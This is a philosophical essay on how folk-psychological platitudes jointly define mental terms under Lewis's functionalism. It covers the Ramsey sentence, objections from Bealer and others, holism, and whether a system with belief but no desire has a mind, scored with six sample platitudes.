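# Interdependence, redundancy and double counting among folk-psychological platitudes

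## How everyday claims about the mind define mental terms together

Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in the creature that has it, not because of what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as its example. Very roughly, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, some anxiety, and wincing or moaning. On this view, any creature with a state that plays this role is in pain, whether the state is a pattern of nerve activity or something in a silicon chip.

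Functionalists disagree about where the list of causes and effects should come from. Psychofunctionalists take it from scientific psychology, while analytic functionalists take it from platitudes, which are common-sense claims about the mind that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. Analytic functionalists hold that these platitudes fix the meanings of words like "belief" and "pain" by assigning each mental state a role, which is a characteristic pattern of causes and effects.

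The description of pain already contains the words "belief" and "desire", and it is hard to see how it could avoid them. Logical behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle hoped to define each mental state by behaviour alone, but a belief leads to no particular behaviour until one adds what the believer wants. Someone who believes it is about to rain may still leave her umbrella at home because she likes singing in the rain. The definition of belief therefore has to mention desire, and the definition of desire has to mention belief, which looks circular. David Lewis avoided the circle by defining all the mental terms at once. He developed this method for scientific theories in general in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and applied it to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). But defining the terms together also makes it hard to say how close a system comes to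 satisfying the definition when it satisfies only part of it.

### The detective's three unknowns

Lewis introduces the method with a story in which a detective, in the drawing room of a country house, reconstructs the murder of Mr. Body. In the detective's account, X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, and Y and Z conferred last week in a bar in Reading. At 11:17 on Tuesday night, Y planted a time bomb in the attic. Seventeen minutes later, X met Z in the billiard room and gave Z a lead pipe. As the bomb went off, X fired three shots into the study.

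In Lewis's example, a detective tells a story about X, Y and Z without explaining who they are. The listeners learn what the names mean from the story alone. X is whoever did the things ascribed to X in the story, and likewise for Y and Z. If the listeners then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. Lewis insists that they deduce this from the meanings of the names and the facts about the three people, rather than adopting it as an extra hypothesis for the sake of simplicity.

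Nobody could have identified X first and then moved on to Z, because the story's description of X includes a meeting with Z, and its description of Z includes a conversation with Y. To test whether Plum is X, the listeners need a candidate for the person Plum met in the billiard room, so they have to test three people together. Similarly, neither x + y = 5 nor x − y = 1 alone fixes the value of x, but together they give x = 3 and y = 2.

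The formal version is short. Treat the whole story as one long sentence, the postulate of a theory T. Call the new names the T-terms, and call every other word in the story an O-term. The "O" does not stand for "observational". An O-term is just a word that the audience understood before the story began, and it may be "bar", "because" or a piece of mathematics. If **t** is the list of new names, the postulate is

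T[**t**].

Now put a variable in place of each new name wherever it occurs. The result is a formula, T[**x**], with no new names left in it. Any list of things that makes the formula true is a *realization* of the theory, as Plum, Peacock and Mustard are of the detective's. Finally, put "there exist" in front:

∃**x** T[**x**].

This is the *Ramsey sentence*, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who first proposed trading theoretical terms for variables. In the example it amounts to the same story with a different beginning, "There exist three people such that ...". Lewis points out that the Ramsey sentence and the original postulate have exactly the same consequences in the old vocabulary, so as an explanation of the blood on the wallpaper the story loses nothing. And the new names can now have an explicit definition:

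**t** = the one **x** such that T[**x**].

X is defined as the first member of the only trio that realizes the story, Y as the second, and Z as the third. These definitions are not circular, because none of the new names appears on the right-hand side.

The words "the one" require that only one trio fit the story. If two different trios fitted it, then on the view of both early papers "X" would name nobody, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. Lewis departed here from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who let the terms name the members of some realization or other. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis changed his mind and leaned towards calling names ambiguous when more than one trio fits. If no trio fits, the names name nothing, like "the moon of Venus". They still mean something, because we know what they would name if things were otherwise.

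Suppose the detective got one time wrong and should have put Y in the attic at 11:37. The story as told is then true of no one, so on a strict reading X, Y and Z do not exist. That is absurd, because correcting one number makes the story true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard. Lewis calls such a trio a *near-realization* of the theory. It does not realize the theory itself, but it does realize some theory that results from a "slight weakening or a slight correction" of it. The terms should name the members of the nearest near-realization, provided that a single one is nearest and it is near enough.

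Lewis's 1972 paper calls the notion of a near-realization "hard to analyze, but easy to understand" and does not say how near is near enough. The 1970 paper suggests keeping the definition exact by finding a weaker theory T′, whose realizations are just the near-realizations of T, and using T′ to define the terms. But somebody still has to decide what goes into T′. By 1994 Lewis was content to call the boundary vague. He supposed that there was no fact of the matter whether "dephlogisticated air", a term from the old theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, refers to oxygen or to nothing.

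### From the murder to the mind

In the case of the mind, common-sense psychology is the story and the mental words are the unexplained names. The method has four steps.

1. Collect the platitudes about how mental states, sensory stimuli and behaviour cause one another. Their usual form is that someone in such-and-such mental states, who receives such-and-such stimuli, tends to go into certain further states and to behave in a certain way. Platitudes that merely classify ("toothache is a kind of pain") belong on the list too.
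2. Join them with "and" into one long sentence.
3. Replace every mental term with a variable, the same variable each time the term recurs.
4. Look for the states that jointly fit, and let the mental terms name them.

At the second step, Lewis preferred a cluster to a plain conjunction, because a single false platitude would make a conjunctive theory false. The cluster is "a disjunction of all conjunctions of most of them", which is true as long as enough of the platitudes are true.

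For the platitudes about pain, the result is this sentence, lightly reworded from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: there exist states x, y, z and w such that bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w and also wincing or moaning. Here x is pain, and y, z and w replace the belief, the desire and the anxiety. But the sentence doesn't determine which of y, z and w is which, because swapping those letters would leave its meaning unchanged. Distinguishing them requires more platitudes, about what beliefs and anxiety do when no one is hurt. A term gets its meaning from the whole list, so a list that is too short defines its terms badly or not at all.

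Lewis later called this kind of definition a "package deal". If folk psychology named only three mental states, L, M and N, it would assign one complex role to the three together, and being in M would mean being in the second state in a trio that fills that role. The mental terms therefore "stand or fall together", in the words of the 1972 paper.

Lewis claimed that our mental words mean what they would have meant if someone in prehistory had proposed common-sense psychology as a theory, with "belief" and "desire" as its new technical terms. He borrowed this story from Wilfrid Sellars and called it a myth, since he did not think it had actually happened. He acknowledged that his evidence for the claim was modest. The hypothesis explains why the platitudes seem true by definition and why many philosophers have found behaviourism at least tempting.

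*Platitudes and Metaphysics*, a paper on this style of analysis, describes a range of views about what counts as a platitude. On a strict view, a platitude is close to a truth by definition, and a person who denies it has misunderstood the word. On a generous view, platitudes include much of what people believe about the subject, and any one of them may turn out to be false. Analytic functionalists tend to take a generous view, which is sensible because psychologists will no doubt find exceptions to many of our everyday generalizations.

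The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* describes folk psychology in Lewis's sense as a theory made up of platitudes that ordinary people are inclined to endorse. That description fits his 1972 paper better than his 1994 one, where he retracts in a note the idea that eliciting the principles is a "mere matter of gathering platitudes". We know folk psychology as we know the grammar of our own language, well enough to tell when a particular explanation breaks the rules but not well enough to recite them. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, quotes a 1973 letter in which Lewis sets a weaker test, that an ordinary person could recognise the principle as something she had believed all along once someone else had formulated and explained it. Lewis never wrote out the full list of principles, and he described what he offered as a recipe for analyses.

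### Six platitudes

A short list illustrates the problems of joint definition as well as a long one does. The six platitudes in the table concern only perception, belief and desire. In the right-hand column, x stands in for perceiving, y for believing and z for desiring.

| | In everyday words | With the mental terms replaced |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A creature tends to perceive what is before its open eyes in good light. | If p is so before its open eyes in good light, it tends to be in x towards p. |
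| L2 | It tends to believe what it perceives. | If it is in x towards p, it tends to be in y towards p. |
| L3 | It tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires. | If it is in z towards q, and in y towards "doing A will bring about q", it tends to do A. |
| L4 | It tends to stop pursuing a thing once it believes it has it. | Once it is in y towards "I have q", it tends to stop pursuing q. |
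| L5 | It tends to believe simple consequences of its beliefs. | If it is in y towards p, and q follows simply from p, it tends to be in y towards q. |
| L6 | It tends to desire what it believes to be a means to what it desires. | If it is in z towards q, and in y towards "m is a means to q", it tends to be in z towards m. |

The Ramsey sentence of the list consists of the six lines in the right-hand column, joined with "and" and preceded by "there exist x, y and z such that". A realization is a trio of states that makes all six lines true, with y being the same state wherever it appears. The letters p, q, m and A mark what a state is about or what the creature does. Lewis recommends treating belief as one state that relates people to many propositions, much as temperature relates bodies to many numbers, so that the list does not need a separate variable for every belief.

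Most of the list is close to things Lewis wrote. The phrase about open eyes and good light comes from a footnote in the 1972 paper, where it helps to define the sensation of red. L2 is based on a 1983 passage, quoted by Elliott, about how to identify the visual experience of roundness. Lewis suggests looking for a state that people usually enter when they have something round in front of them, and that usually leads them to believe that they do. L3 condenses Lewis's statement, in the full text of *Reduction of Mind*, that beliefs and desires tend to cause behaviour that serves the desires according to the beliefs. L5 and L6 express the modest rationality that, on Lewis's account, common sense attributes to everybody. L5 covers only simple consequences because everyone knows that people often overlook what follows from their own beliefs.

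The word "tends" is there for the same reason, so a person who on one occasion refuses to believe her eyes is not a counterexample to L2. Lewis went much further and allowed for the determined deceiver, and for someone who is completely and incurably paralysed but has a rich mental life. He could do this because, as Elliott stresses, the roles describe what a state normally does in a kind of creature, and a single member of that kind may be an exception.

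"Do" and "pursue" must be O-terms if the definition is to avoid circularity, but ordinary descriptions of action are full of mental content. Saying that a footballer passed to a teammate implies something about what she wanted and thought. Lewis shows how to remove this content by saying only that her body moved in such a way that, had there been a ball in front of her and a teammate at a suitable distance, the ball would have come within the teammate's reach. That could be true of a mindless contraption thrashing about in free fall. Similarly, in L4, to pursue q is just to behave in ways that would bring q about in ordinary circumstances.

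### Two incomplete systems and a simple score

Two systems each fit part of the list. The *recorder* watches a yard through cameras, which count as eyes here. It registers what is there and works out simple consequences. For example, if the van is in the yard and the yard is inside the fence, it works out that the van is inside the fence. It never acts to bring about any outcome. The *typed-input planner* has no cameras, microphone or other senses. People type facts and goals into it, and it stores them, works out steps towards the goals, and issues commands to carry out the steps. It stops when it has stored the information that a goal is met. Both systems are assumed to be normal examples of their kind, so damage does not explain what they lack.

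People have built or proposed systems similar to both the recorder and the planner. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the safest form of AI is "strictly non-agentic", and proposes a "Scientist AI" that would model the world and answer questions without having goals. The recorder also lacks goals, but it doesn't answer questions. The planner has a closer match in the language agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). These are programs that wrap a large language model in a structure of written memories and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, such agents receive their surroundings as text and act by producing text. One of them, whose starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. On this account, the best candidate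 for an agent's belief that P is a sentence to that effect in its memory, and the best candidate for a desire is a sentence beginning "You desire that".

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that Lewis's functionalism implies "more or less directly" that language agents can have beliefs and desires, since their designers built them to work as the platitudes describe. That may be right about L3 to L6. But if the platitudes define perception together with belief and desire, then an agent whose only input is text raises the question of whether it can have any of the three, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not address.

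Neither test system realizes the six platitudes, because the recorder has no state to put for z and the planner has none to put for x. Either could still be a near-realization, but the method includes no way to measure nearness. *Platitudes and Metaphysics* reports that in practice philosophers look for the candidate that satisfies most of the role, or the most important parts of it, and concedes that this remains "more of an art than a science".

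The obvious way to make it less of an art is to count. Give a system a mark s₁ for L1, s₂ for L2 and so on, each mark being 1 if the system has states that behave as the platitude describes and 0 if it does not, and add the marks up, with weights w₁ to w₆ if some platitudes matter more than others:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + w₆s₆) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + w₆).

This is an *additive score*. What defines it is that each item contributes separately, so that a mark for L2 is worth the same whatever happens with L3. One convention is necessary before anyone can use it. A system that desires nothing never fails to act on its desires, and in that empty sense it satisfies L3 perfectly. Let empty satisfaction earn no marks. With equal weights the recorder then gets L1, L2 and L5, or 3 out of 6. The planner gets L3 to L6, or 4 out of 6. (It would get 5 if reading a typed message counted as perceiving,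 in which case L2 would hold of it as well.)

These numbers may not mean that the recorder is halfway to having a mind and the planner two thirds of the way. The recorder got marks for L2 and L5, which are both platitudes about belief. But L3 and L6 also help to define belief, and both mention desire too. If the recorder has no desires, the state it got those marks for may not be belief, and then perhaps it should not keep them.

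The planner's total may also include two marks for what is largely one achievement, because L4 may repeat much of L3. If a creature does only what it believes will bring about something it desires, it has no reason to keep pursuing a thing it believes it already has, so it stops, as L4 requires. Splitting L3 into several narrower platitudes about different sorts of action could raise the score further without any change to the planner.

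Observers cannot directly check whether a system has a state that behaves like desire, so they score it using indicators. One observer notes that the planner takes steps towards a goal, another notes that it names the same goal when asked what it is working on, and each adds a point in favour of desire. Both observations may be due to a single stored sentence. If so, the indicators are correlated, since a planner will tend to show both signs or neither depending on whether it stores that sentence, and adding both points counts the same fact twice.

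## What it means for one mental role to depend on another

The doubt about the recorder's marks for L2 and L5 rested on the assumption that belief depends on desire. That assumption is ambiguous, because people who call mental states interdependent may mean any of four things. For belief and desire, the four meanings are as follows.

1. Definitional dependence: the definition of belief mentions desire.
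2. Existential dependence: nothing can have beliefs unless it has desires.
3. Epistemic dependence: nobody can find out what a creature believes without assuming something about what it desires.
4. Correlation: across creatures, beliefs and desires tend to be present together or absent together.

L3 and L6 each mention both belief and desire, so the six platitudes make belief definitionally dependent on desire. This alone implies none of the other three claims.

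A definition can mention something without requiring it to exist. The definition of "bachelor" mentions marriage, yet there could be bachelors on an island where nobody had ever married. Similarly, L3 describes what a creature with certain beliefs tends to do if it desires something, but doesn't imply that it desires anything. To derive existential dependence from L3, we must add that empty satisfaction does not count, so that some state in the creature's kind has to play the role of desire. Even then, a single member of the kind could have no desires and still have beliefs, because she would be in the state that plays the role of belief in the rest of her kind.

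Lewis's cluster further weakens the connection between belief and desire, because it requires only that most of the platitudes hold. Suppose "most" means at least four of the six. One of the fifteen possible sets of four (L1, L2, L4 and L5) does not mention desire. Suppose also that the recorder has a gate motor that starts every evening at eight, whatever the recorder has registered, and stops when the recorder registers that the gate is shut. In the purely behavioural sense of "pursue", the machine pursues a shut gate and stops when the gate is shut. It therefore satisfies L4 as well as L1, L2 and L5, though nothing in it plays the role of desire. The mention of desire in the definition does not settle whether the machine's states deserve to be called beliefs.

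Epistemic dependence does not follow either. If a van stands in daylight before a dog's open eyes, an observer can conclude from L1 and L2 that the dog probably believes there is a van, without assuming anything about what the dog wants. Beliefs about absent things are harder, since the observer often has to infer them from choices, which also reflect desires. The reverse inference also fails. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, grants that an interpreter must judge a whole assignment of attitudes against all the evidence, but points out that people choose between theories of any kind this way. Judging attitudes this way does not show that their contents depend on one another, just as judging theories about comets this way does not show that comets do.

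As for correlation, let p₁₁ be the proportion of systems with both beliefs and desires, p₁₀ the proportion with beliefs only, p₀₁ the proportion with desires only, and p₀₀ the proportion with neither. The correlation is positive when

p₁₁p₀₀ > p₁₀p₀₁.

A definition does not constrain these proportions, but existential dependence does, because it makes p₁₀ zero. The correlation then cannot be negative, and it is positive as long as some systems have both states and some have neither. Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, similarly describes correlation as the result of gaps in the combinations of values that can occur. But a strong correlation can exist without any definitional link. For example, animals with hearts nearly always have kidneys, even though hearts are not defined in terms of kidneys.

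### The circularity objection

According to its critics, behaviourism failed because of definitional dependence. In *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, Schlosser begins with a simple behaviourist analysis, on which someone believes that p if and only if she would assert that p when asked. This fails for someone who wants to hide her opinion. The behaviourist can reply that she is still disposed to assert it and that her wish for secrecy only masks the disposition, as a protective coating can keep a fragile glass from breaking. Schlosser thinks this removes the counterexample but misses its point, which is that belief is by nature connected with desire. If the behaviourist adds this connection to the analysis ("unless she wants to hide it"), the definition then contains a mental term.

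Desire depends on belief in the same way. A desire for food produces a trip to the refrigerator if the person believes there is food in it, but may not otherwise. Bealer (1978), in *An Inconsistency in Functionalism*, finds the same dependence in the causes of desire. Going without food may produce a desire for food in someone who believes that eating will relieve hunger, but not in someone who believes it will cause painful cramps. Substituting one definition into the other does not remove the dependence, because belief then becomes the state that produces a trip to the refrigerator when combined with the state that produces a trip to the refrigerator when combined with belief, and so on without end.

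Lewis's method removes the circle by defining both words at once. In Bealer's version of it, belief and desire are relations between a creature and what it believes or desires. Let A(B, D) be the theory with the variable B in place of "believes" and D in place of "desires", so that only words for stimuli, behaviour and causation are left. Each word then gets its definition from its place in a pair of relations that fits the theory:

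x believes p if and only if ∃B∃D [A(B, D) and B(x, p)]

x desires q if and only if ∃B∃D [A(B, D) and D(x, q)].

The right-hand side of the definition of belief still describes what desire does, but it uses the name D, so anyone can understand it without knowing what desire is. Belief is still definitionally dependent on desire, but the definition is no longer circular.

The formula can still give the wrong result. Suppose L3 were the whole theory, and let D be a relation that never holds. L3 is then true whatever B is, so by the definition everybody believes everything. A longer list of platitudes helps to prevent this, as does requiring that exactly one pair of relations fit. Båve, in *Self-Consciousness and Reductive Functionalism*, adds that the states must be reasonably natural, since otherwise the definitions become trivial. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species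 of Reduction*, warn that a set of axioms does not in general define each term in it, and that the comparison with simultaneous equations can mislead. For example, the equations x + y = 5 and 2x + 2y = 10 leave x undetermined.

In a 1966 passage that Bealer quotes, Lewis says his theory has an advantage over behaviourism because it can freely define mental states in terms of one another, while behaviourism can do this only where the interdefinition can be eliminated. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can have the same freedom if they accept that dispositions have causal bases, as a glass's fragility has a basis in its molecular structure, and quantify over those bases. That seems right, although a behaviourist who says that inner states act on one another has already conceded much of what Lewis wanted.

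### Bealer's objection

Bealer argues that wherever this way of defining mental terms succeeds, it vindicates the behaviourists. He describes functionalists as holding that mental words have functional definitions like the pair above but no ordinary explicit definitions in behavioural terms, and he argues that they cannot consistently hold both views.

The functional definition of belief is provably correct within a theory only if the facts in the old vocabulary, together with the theory, settle who believes what. If two different assignments of beliefs were compatible with the same behavioural facts, no formula about behaviour could pick out the right one. Bealer then applies a theorem that the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved for first-order logic, which quantifies over things but not over their properties. Whenever a first-order theory settles a term in this way, it also implies an explicit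 definition of that term in the old vocabulary, though the definition may be long and hard to find. For instance, if a theory implies that everything is either T or O and that nothing is both, then the facts about O settle the facts about T, and the explicit definition is that a thing is T if and only if it is not O. So if the functional definition of belief works, belief can also be defined in behavioural terms with no hidden B and D, which functionalists had denied.

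Griffin (2023), in *Is Functionalism Inconsistent?*, traces the argument from Ned Block and Neil Tennant in the 1980s to Hans Halvorson, who revived and refined it in 2019. In a later abstract of the paper, Griffin (2024) objects that the argument relies on two different senses of "definable", and that it fails in logics stronger than first-order logic if their consequence relation is not compact (that is, if a conclusion can follow from infinitely many premises without following from any finite number of them). Van Benthem makes a related point about second-order logic, which quantifies over properties. There, one can turn any implicit definition into an explicit one just by putting existential quantifiers in front of the unwanted vocabulary, which is essentially what Lewis does. Van Benthem calls the resulting reduction harmless.

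A more direct reply is that Beth's theorem applies only if logic and the theory together leave one way to assign the term in every possible domain. Lewis requires only that exactly one set of states in fact fits the theory. Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only trio who fit the detective's story, but logic does not rule out a second trio with the same history, so the theorem does not apply to "X".

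Bealer also considers this weaker standard and concedes that the simple equivalence fails under it. In arithmetic, "less than" and addition have functional definitions in terms of zero and the successor function, but no first-order ones. To recover his result, he counts a hierarchy of second-order definitions as "ordinary" and argues that cognitive psychology deals with a countable domain that its non-mental vocabulary can order. Functionalists who denied that behaviour could define belief were probably not denying that such definitions exist. Lewis did not reject reduction either, since Butterfield and Gomes read his functionalism as a kind of reduction. The 1978 argument therefore does little to weaken analytic functionalism, even if it is a problem for functionalists who wanted provable definitions without reduction.

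Bealer's later argument, in *The Self-Consciousness Argument*, is harder to answer. People in pain who attend to their own state tend to believe that they are in pain. The word "pain" occurs twice in this platitude, the second time inside what the person believes. If a variable replaces both occurrences, and the state that fits is the firing of certain nerve fibres, then the definition implies that the person believes her fibres are firing, which nobody learns by introspection. If the second occurrence stays as it is, the definition of pain contains the word "pain" and is circular again. Bealer thinks the only solution is to let the variables range over mental properties themselves. That preserves simultaneous definition but gives up the aim of constructing the mental from the physical, which was a large part of functionalism's appeal.

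Båve accepts that this refutes the standard reductive version. The best reply he finds is that the concept of pain gets its content from its role in thinking, not from the property it stands for, so the physical state is never part of what the person believes. But this reply makes functionalism depend on a contentious theory of meaning. L1 to L6 avoid the problem because none of them puts a mental word inside the content of a belief or desire, but that is only because the list is so short. Any full list would cover self-knowledge, and Båve is convinced by Bealer's counterexamples to definitions that omit it.

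### Atomism, molecularism, anatomism and holism

If belief depends on other mental states, it matters how many. The usual terms for this come from a debate about the contents of beliefs, or what beliefs are about. Block (1998) distinguishes three positions in *Holism*. Atomists hold that a belief has its content independently of its relations to any other beliefs. Molecularists hold that its content depends on a fairly small part of the believer's web of beliefs, which people with very different theories might share. Holists hold that its content depends on the belief's place in a whole theory, or even in everything the person believes.

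Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore introduced a fourth term, *anatomistic*, in a 1992 book on holism. A property is anatomistic if, whenever one thing has it, something else must have it too. Ludwig's example is being a letter of an alphabet, since a mark counts as a letter only as a member of a system of letters. Fodor and Lepore officially define a holistic property as one that many other things must have if anything has it. Ludwig objects that this definition is about how many things have the property, when it should be about a relation between them. Contents might always come in large numbers without any of them depending on the others. For holism, he requires that the content of each thought depend in part on the content of *every* other thought of the same kind that the person has. If it depends only on some of them, the view is molecularism.

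All four positions have counterparts about attitude types, that is, about what makes a state a belief rather than a desire or a perception. In Block's lottery example, the belief that one will win and the desire to win have the same content, but only the belief leads to test-driving a Ferrari.

| | What gives a belief its content? | What makes a state a belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomism | Nothing about the person's other beliefs | Nothing about other types of mental state |
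| Anatomism | No belief can have content unless at least one other does | No creature can have only one type of mental state |
| Molecularism | Relations to a limited group of other beliefs | Relations to a few other types, such as perception and desire |
| Holism | Relations to all the person's other beliefs | Relations to all other types of mental state |

L1 to L6 concern only the right-hand column. The letters p and q stand for any content, so the platitudes do not explain how a belief comes to be about vans rather than gates. If there could be a creature whose only belief is that pressing a lever brings food, and whose only desire is for food, then holism about contents is false. Yet that creature's belief and desire could interact exactly as L3 describes. Fodor, an atomist about contents, thinks there could be a mind with only one belief.

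Much of the worry about holism concerns the contents of mental states. If the content of each belief depends on the content of every other, then two people who disagree about anything share no beliefs, and a person who learns something new keeps none of her old ones. Ludwig thinks hardly anyone has seriously held a view this extreme. Block notes that holists about contents can still accept general laws of the form "for any action and any goal", and he gives an example close to L3. So a functionalist can ask how types of attitude depend on one another without settling the dispute about contents.

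Holism about types also has a problem. According to Block, a functional theory of the whole mind has to include every difference in stimuli and responses that could matter mentally. If one person's pains lead to "darn" and another's to "damn", their pains have different roles, and so do their desires to avoid pain and the beliefs that interact with those desires. Two people who differ even this slightly would share no type of mental state. Analytic functionalism largely avoids this result, because no platitude distinguishes "darn" from "damn", but this raises the question of which platitudes belong on the list.

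### From some partners to all

Bilgrami (1998) reports in *Reference and Naturalism* that Fodor thought anyone who gave up atomism would end up a holist. Block attributes to Fodor and Lepore, among others, an argument that starts from the claim that some of a belief's inferential links help make it the belief it is. The argument concludes that if no principled line separates those links from the rest, all of them do. Applied to types of attitude, it would imply that if belief depends on desire, it also depends on fear, hope, toothache and everything else that folk psychology mentions.

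Block calls this a fallacy, since the lack of a sharp line between bald people and others does not make everyone bald. But he thinks the argument has a point, because the molecularist still has to say which links are defining. Baldness is vague along a known scale, roughly how much hair someone has and where. If a defining link has to be true purely by virtue of meaning, and W. V. Quine was right to doubt that any claim is, then defining links have no such scale and no clear cases. Block observes that this would not help holists, because they say that all the links are defining, and on these assumptions none of them would be.

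An analytic functionalist can judge whether a claim is a platitude by how widely people know it and know that others know it. By that measure L3 is clearly a platitude, and a claim about how a particular swear word affects the rest of the mind clearly is not. The measure is not enough by itself, since everybody knows that everybody believes the sun rises, and that is no part of what makes a state a belief. The functionalist must also restrict the list to claims about what mental states typically cause and what typically causes them, and people will disagree about borderline cases. Lewis's cluster makes these disagreements matter less, since no single platitude in it is indispensable. But as Block notes, it also increases the risk that more than one candidate will fit.

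Holism about types can also arise through a chain of platitudes, with no argument about where to draw lines. In *Kim's Functionalism*, a paper on the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, the author thinks it likely that functional roles are so entangled that a complete definition of one type of mental state would have to define them all. Whether that is so depends on the list. Add to L1 to L6 the platitude that toothache tends to keep a creature awake. Write L for the six old lines, M for the new one and w for toothache. The Ramsey sentence is now

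∃x∃y∃z∃w [L(x, y, z) and M(w)],

which is equivalent to

∃x∃y∃z L(x, y, z) and ∃w M(w).

The sentence splits into two, and the definition of belief no longer mentions toothache. But if we add that creatures with toothache tend to desire to be rid of it, w and z occur in the same line and the sentence no longer splits. Toothache is then linked to belief through desire. Since everyday platitudes relate most mental states to belief or desire, such chains probably connect nearly all of them.

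This result concerns only how mental states are defined. The definition of belief may, through a chain of platitudes, involve every other mental state, but a creature can have beliefs without having all of those states. For example, no one would doubt that a creature had beliefs merely because neither it nor any other member of its kind ever had a toothache.

### The links among the six platitudes

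For a list as short as L1 to L6 one can draw the links. Join two roles with a line whenever a platitude mentions both:

```
perception --- L2 --- belief --- L3, L6 --- desire
```

L1 connects perception to the surroundings, L3 and L4 connect the system to behaviour, and L5 connects belief to itself. The lines have no arrowheads because they do not stand for causes. In L2, perception causes belief, but the platitude helps to define both.

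| Role | Platitudes that mention it | Partner roles | Platitudes that mention it and no other role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | L1, L2 | belief | L1 |
| Belief | L2, L3, L4, L5, L6 | perception, desire | L4, L5 |
| Desire | L3, L6 | belief | none |

Belief is by far the most connected role. It appears in five of the six platitudes, so removing it would leave only L1. Perception and desire have no direct link to each other.

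The table also shows that belief and desire do not depend on each other equally, a difference that the word "interdependence" obscures. Striking out every platitude that mentions desire still leaves belief with L2, L4 and L5, but striking out every platitude that mentions belief leaves desire with none. On this list, then, a state could more plausibly count as belief in the absence of desire than as desire in the absence of belief.

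The gap between the two roles may reflect the mind, the choice of platitudes, or both. Suppose we added the platitude that a creature tends to desire food when it has gone without. Desire would then have a platitude that doesn't mention belief, and the gap would narrow. But Bealer's example of the person who expects cramps counts against adding it in that form, because whether hunger produces the desire depends on what the person believes about eating. If we included that condition, the new platitude would mention belief too, and desire would again have no platitude of its own.

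## Belief without desire: partial mind or no mind?

Two of the recorder's three marks are for platitudes about belief, L2 and L5. A critic can argue that it deserves neither, because a system without desires has no beliefs:

1. Belief is whatever state fills the belief role.
2. The belief role includes producing action jointly with desire.
3. Where nothing fills the desire role, nothing fills the belief role.
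4. Nothing in the recorder fills the desire role.
5. So the recorder has no beliefs.

We can call this the *incoherence argument*, since it implies that the idea of a mind with beliefs and no desires makes no sense. If the argument is sound, the recorder has no mind rather than a partial one, and its records resemble beliefs in some respects without being beliefs.

Premise 3 has respectable support. Robert Stalnaker defines the belief that P as a tendency to do what would get one what one wants, whatever that is, if P and one's other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) quote this definition in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* to show that belief and desire are inseparable for philosophers who think beliefs exist to make sense of behaviour. Lewis comes close to premise 3 in his 1972 paper, where he argues that nobody has particular beliefs and desires unless something occupies the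 causal roles of both, and that only states with the right lawful connections to behaviour can occupy those roles.

A functionalist has to accept premise 1 in some form, but "fills" could mean "fills perfectly" or "fills well enough". Lewis allows near-realizations, which favours the second reading, and on that reading a state might fill the belief role without doing everything the role includes. Premise 2 follows from L3 if L1 to L6 are the definition. But premise 3 does not follow from the first two. A smoke alarm in an empty house is still a smoke alarm even though it has nobody to wake, and a state might similarly fill the belief role in a creature without desires.

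Premise 3 may also exclude more than the critic wants. L2 connects perception with belief just as L3 connects belief with desire. If a missing partner is enough to disqualify a state, then the recorder, having no beliefs, doesn't perceive anything either, and its score drops to zero. The planner has no senses, so by the same reasoning it has no beliefs, and therefore no desires. Someone who readily denies that the recorder has a mind may hesitate to say the same of the planner, which works out steps towards its goals, takes them, and stops when it has finished. To keep the planner and exclude the recorder, the critic needs a reason to treat L3 as more important than L2.

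### Conjuncts and cluster members

Lewis's method allows such a ranking. A platitude can be included in the definition as a *conjunct*, which every realization must satisfy, or as a *cluster member*, which a realization may fail to satisfy as long as it satisfies most of the others. He uses this distinction at the end of the 1972 paper, when he discusses introspection. Pain and the belief that one is in pain are different states. If causal roles define both, it seems the belief could occur without the pain, and D. M. Armstrong had concluded that causal definitions are incompatible with infallible introspection.

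Lewis disagrees, because on his version of the method the mental terms "stand or fall together". Suppose that one platitude rules out believing that one is in pain when one is not. Suppose also that this platitude is a conjunct of common-sense psychology, and so important that states which ever violate it are not even a near-realization of the theory. If the state that usually plays the role of this belief then occurs in someone without the state that usually plays the role of pain, her states no longer come near to fitting common-sense psychology. So the first state is not a belief that she is in pain, and, as Lewis accepts, she is not in "any mental state whatever". Introspection is then infallible, because someone with no mental states has no mistaken belief about pain. Lewis neither endorses nor rejects the two suppositions.

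The incoherence argument has the same structure, with L3 in place of the platitude about pain, and its success depends on what status L3 has:

- If L3 is a conjunct of this strict kind, the recorder has no mental states.
- If all six platitudes are cluster members and any four are enough, the recorder falls short by one. Adding the gate motor that starts every evening at eight would give it L4 and bring it up to four.
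- If L3 is a conjunct and any three of the other five are enough, the planner qualifies with L4, L5 and L6. The recorder does not, with or without the motor.

The critic needs the third arrangement, and there is some support for it. L3 is the only one of the six platitudes in which a belief starts any behaviour. L4 describes only how behaviour ends, and the others describe how the surroundings lead to a state or how one state leads to another. If beliefs never affected what people set out to do, people would have had little use for the word "belief". This explains why we have the concept, but it doesn't show that something must satisfy L3 to fall under it.

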